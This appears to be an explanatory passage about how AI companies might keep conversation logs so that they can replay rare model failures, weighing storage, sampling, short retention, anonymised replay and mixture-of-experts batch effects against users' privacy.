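The engineers could solve this case only because the company had kept the whole conversation. Keeping every conversation is technically feasible. If 2.5 billion messages a day each came with 5,000 tokens of context, at four bytes per token, the logs would grow by about 50 terabytes a day. But they would contain people's medical questions, legal problems and private documents, and almost none of the logged data would help to explain a failure.

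Saving only a small random sample of conversations would protect more people's privacy, but it would be nearly useless for investigating a single rare failure. If an error happens once and the company saves 1% of conversations, there is a 1% chance that it saved the one with the error. Strict access rules can also make failures harder to investigate, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025.

One compromise is to keep complete records for a short time and delete them unless the user reports a problem and agrees to an investigation. This would miss harm that takes longer to appear, such as the effects of a wrong dose over several weeks. The company could keep less sensitive details for longer, including the model and software versions, seed and chip type. Activation fingerprints would need more care, because someone with access to the model could test whether a guessed text produces the same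 fingerprint.

Removing names and other personal details before the investigation is risky, because it changes the tokens and may remove the combination that caused the error. The company could instead replay the original text without anyone reading it, then replace the personal details with invented ones and replay it again. If the error recurs, engineers can work on the altered version and delete the original. If it doesn't, someone may have to read the private text to find out why.

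For most models, recording the batch size and how the software divided up the work should be enough to replay a failure exactly. But Karvonen and colleagues note that in some mixture-of-experts models, the path of one user's tokens through the network can depend on the other requests in the batch. Reproducing one user's failure exactly could then require the private messages of other users in the same batch.
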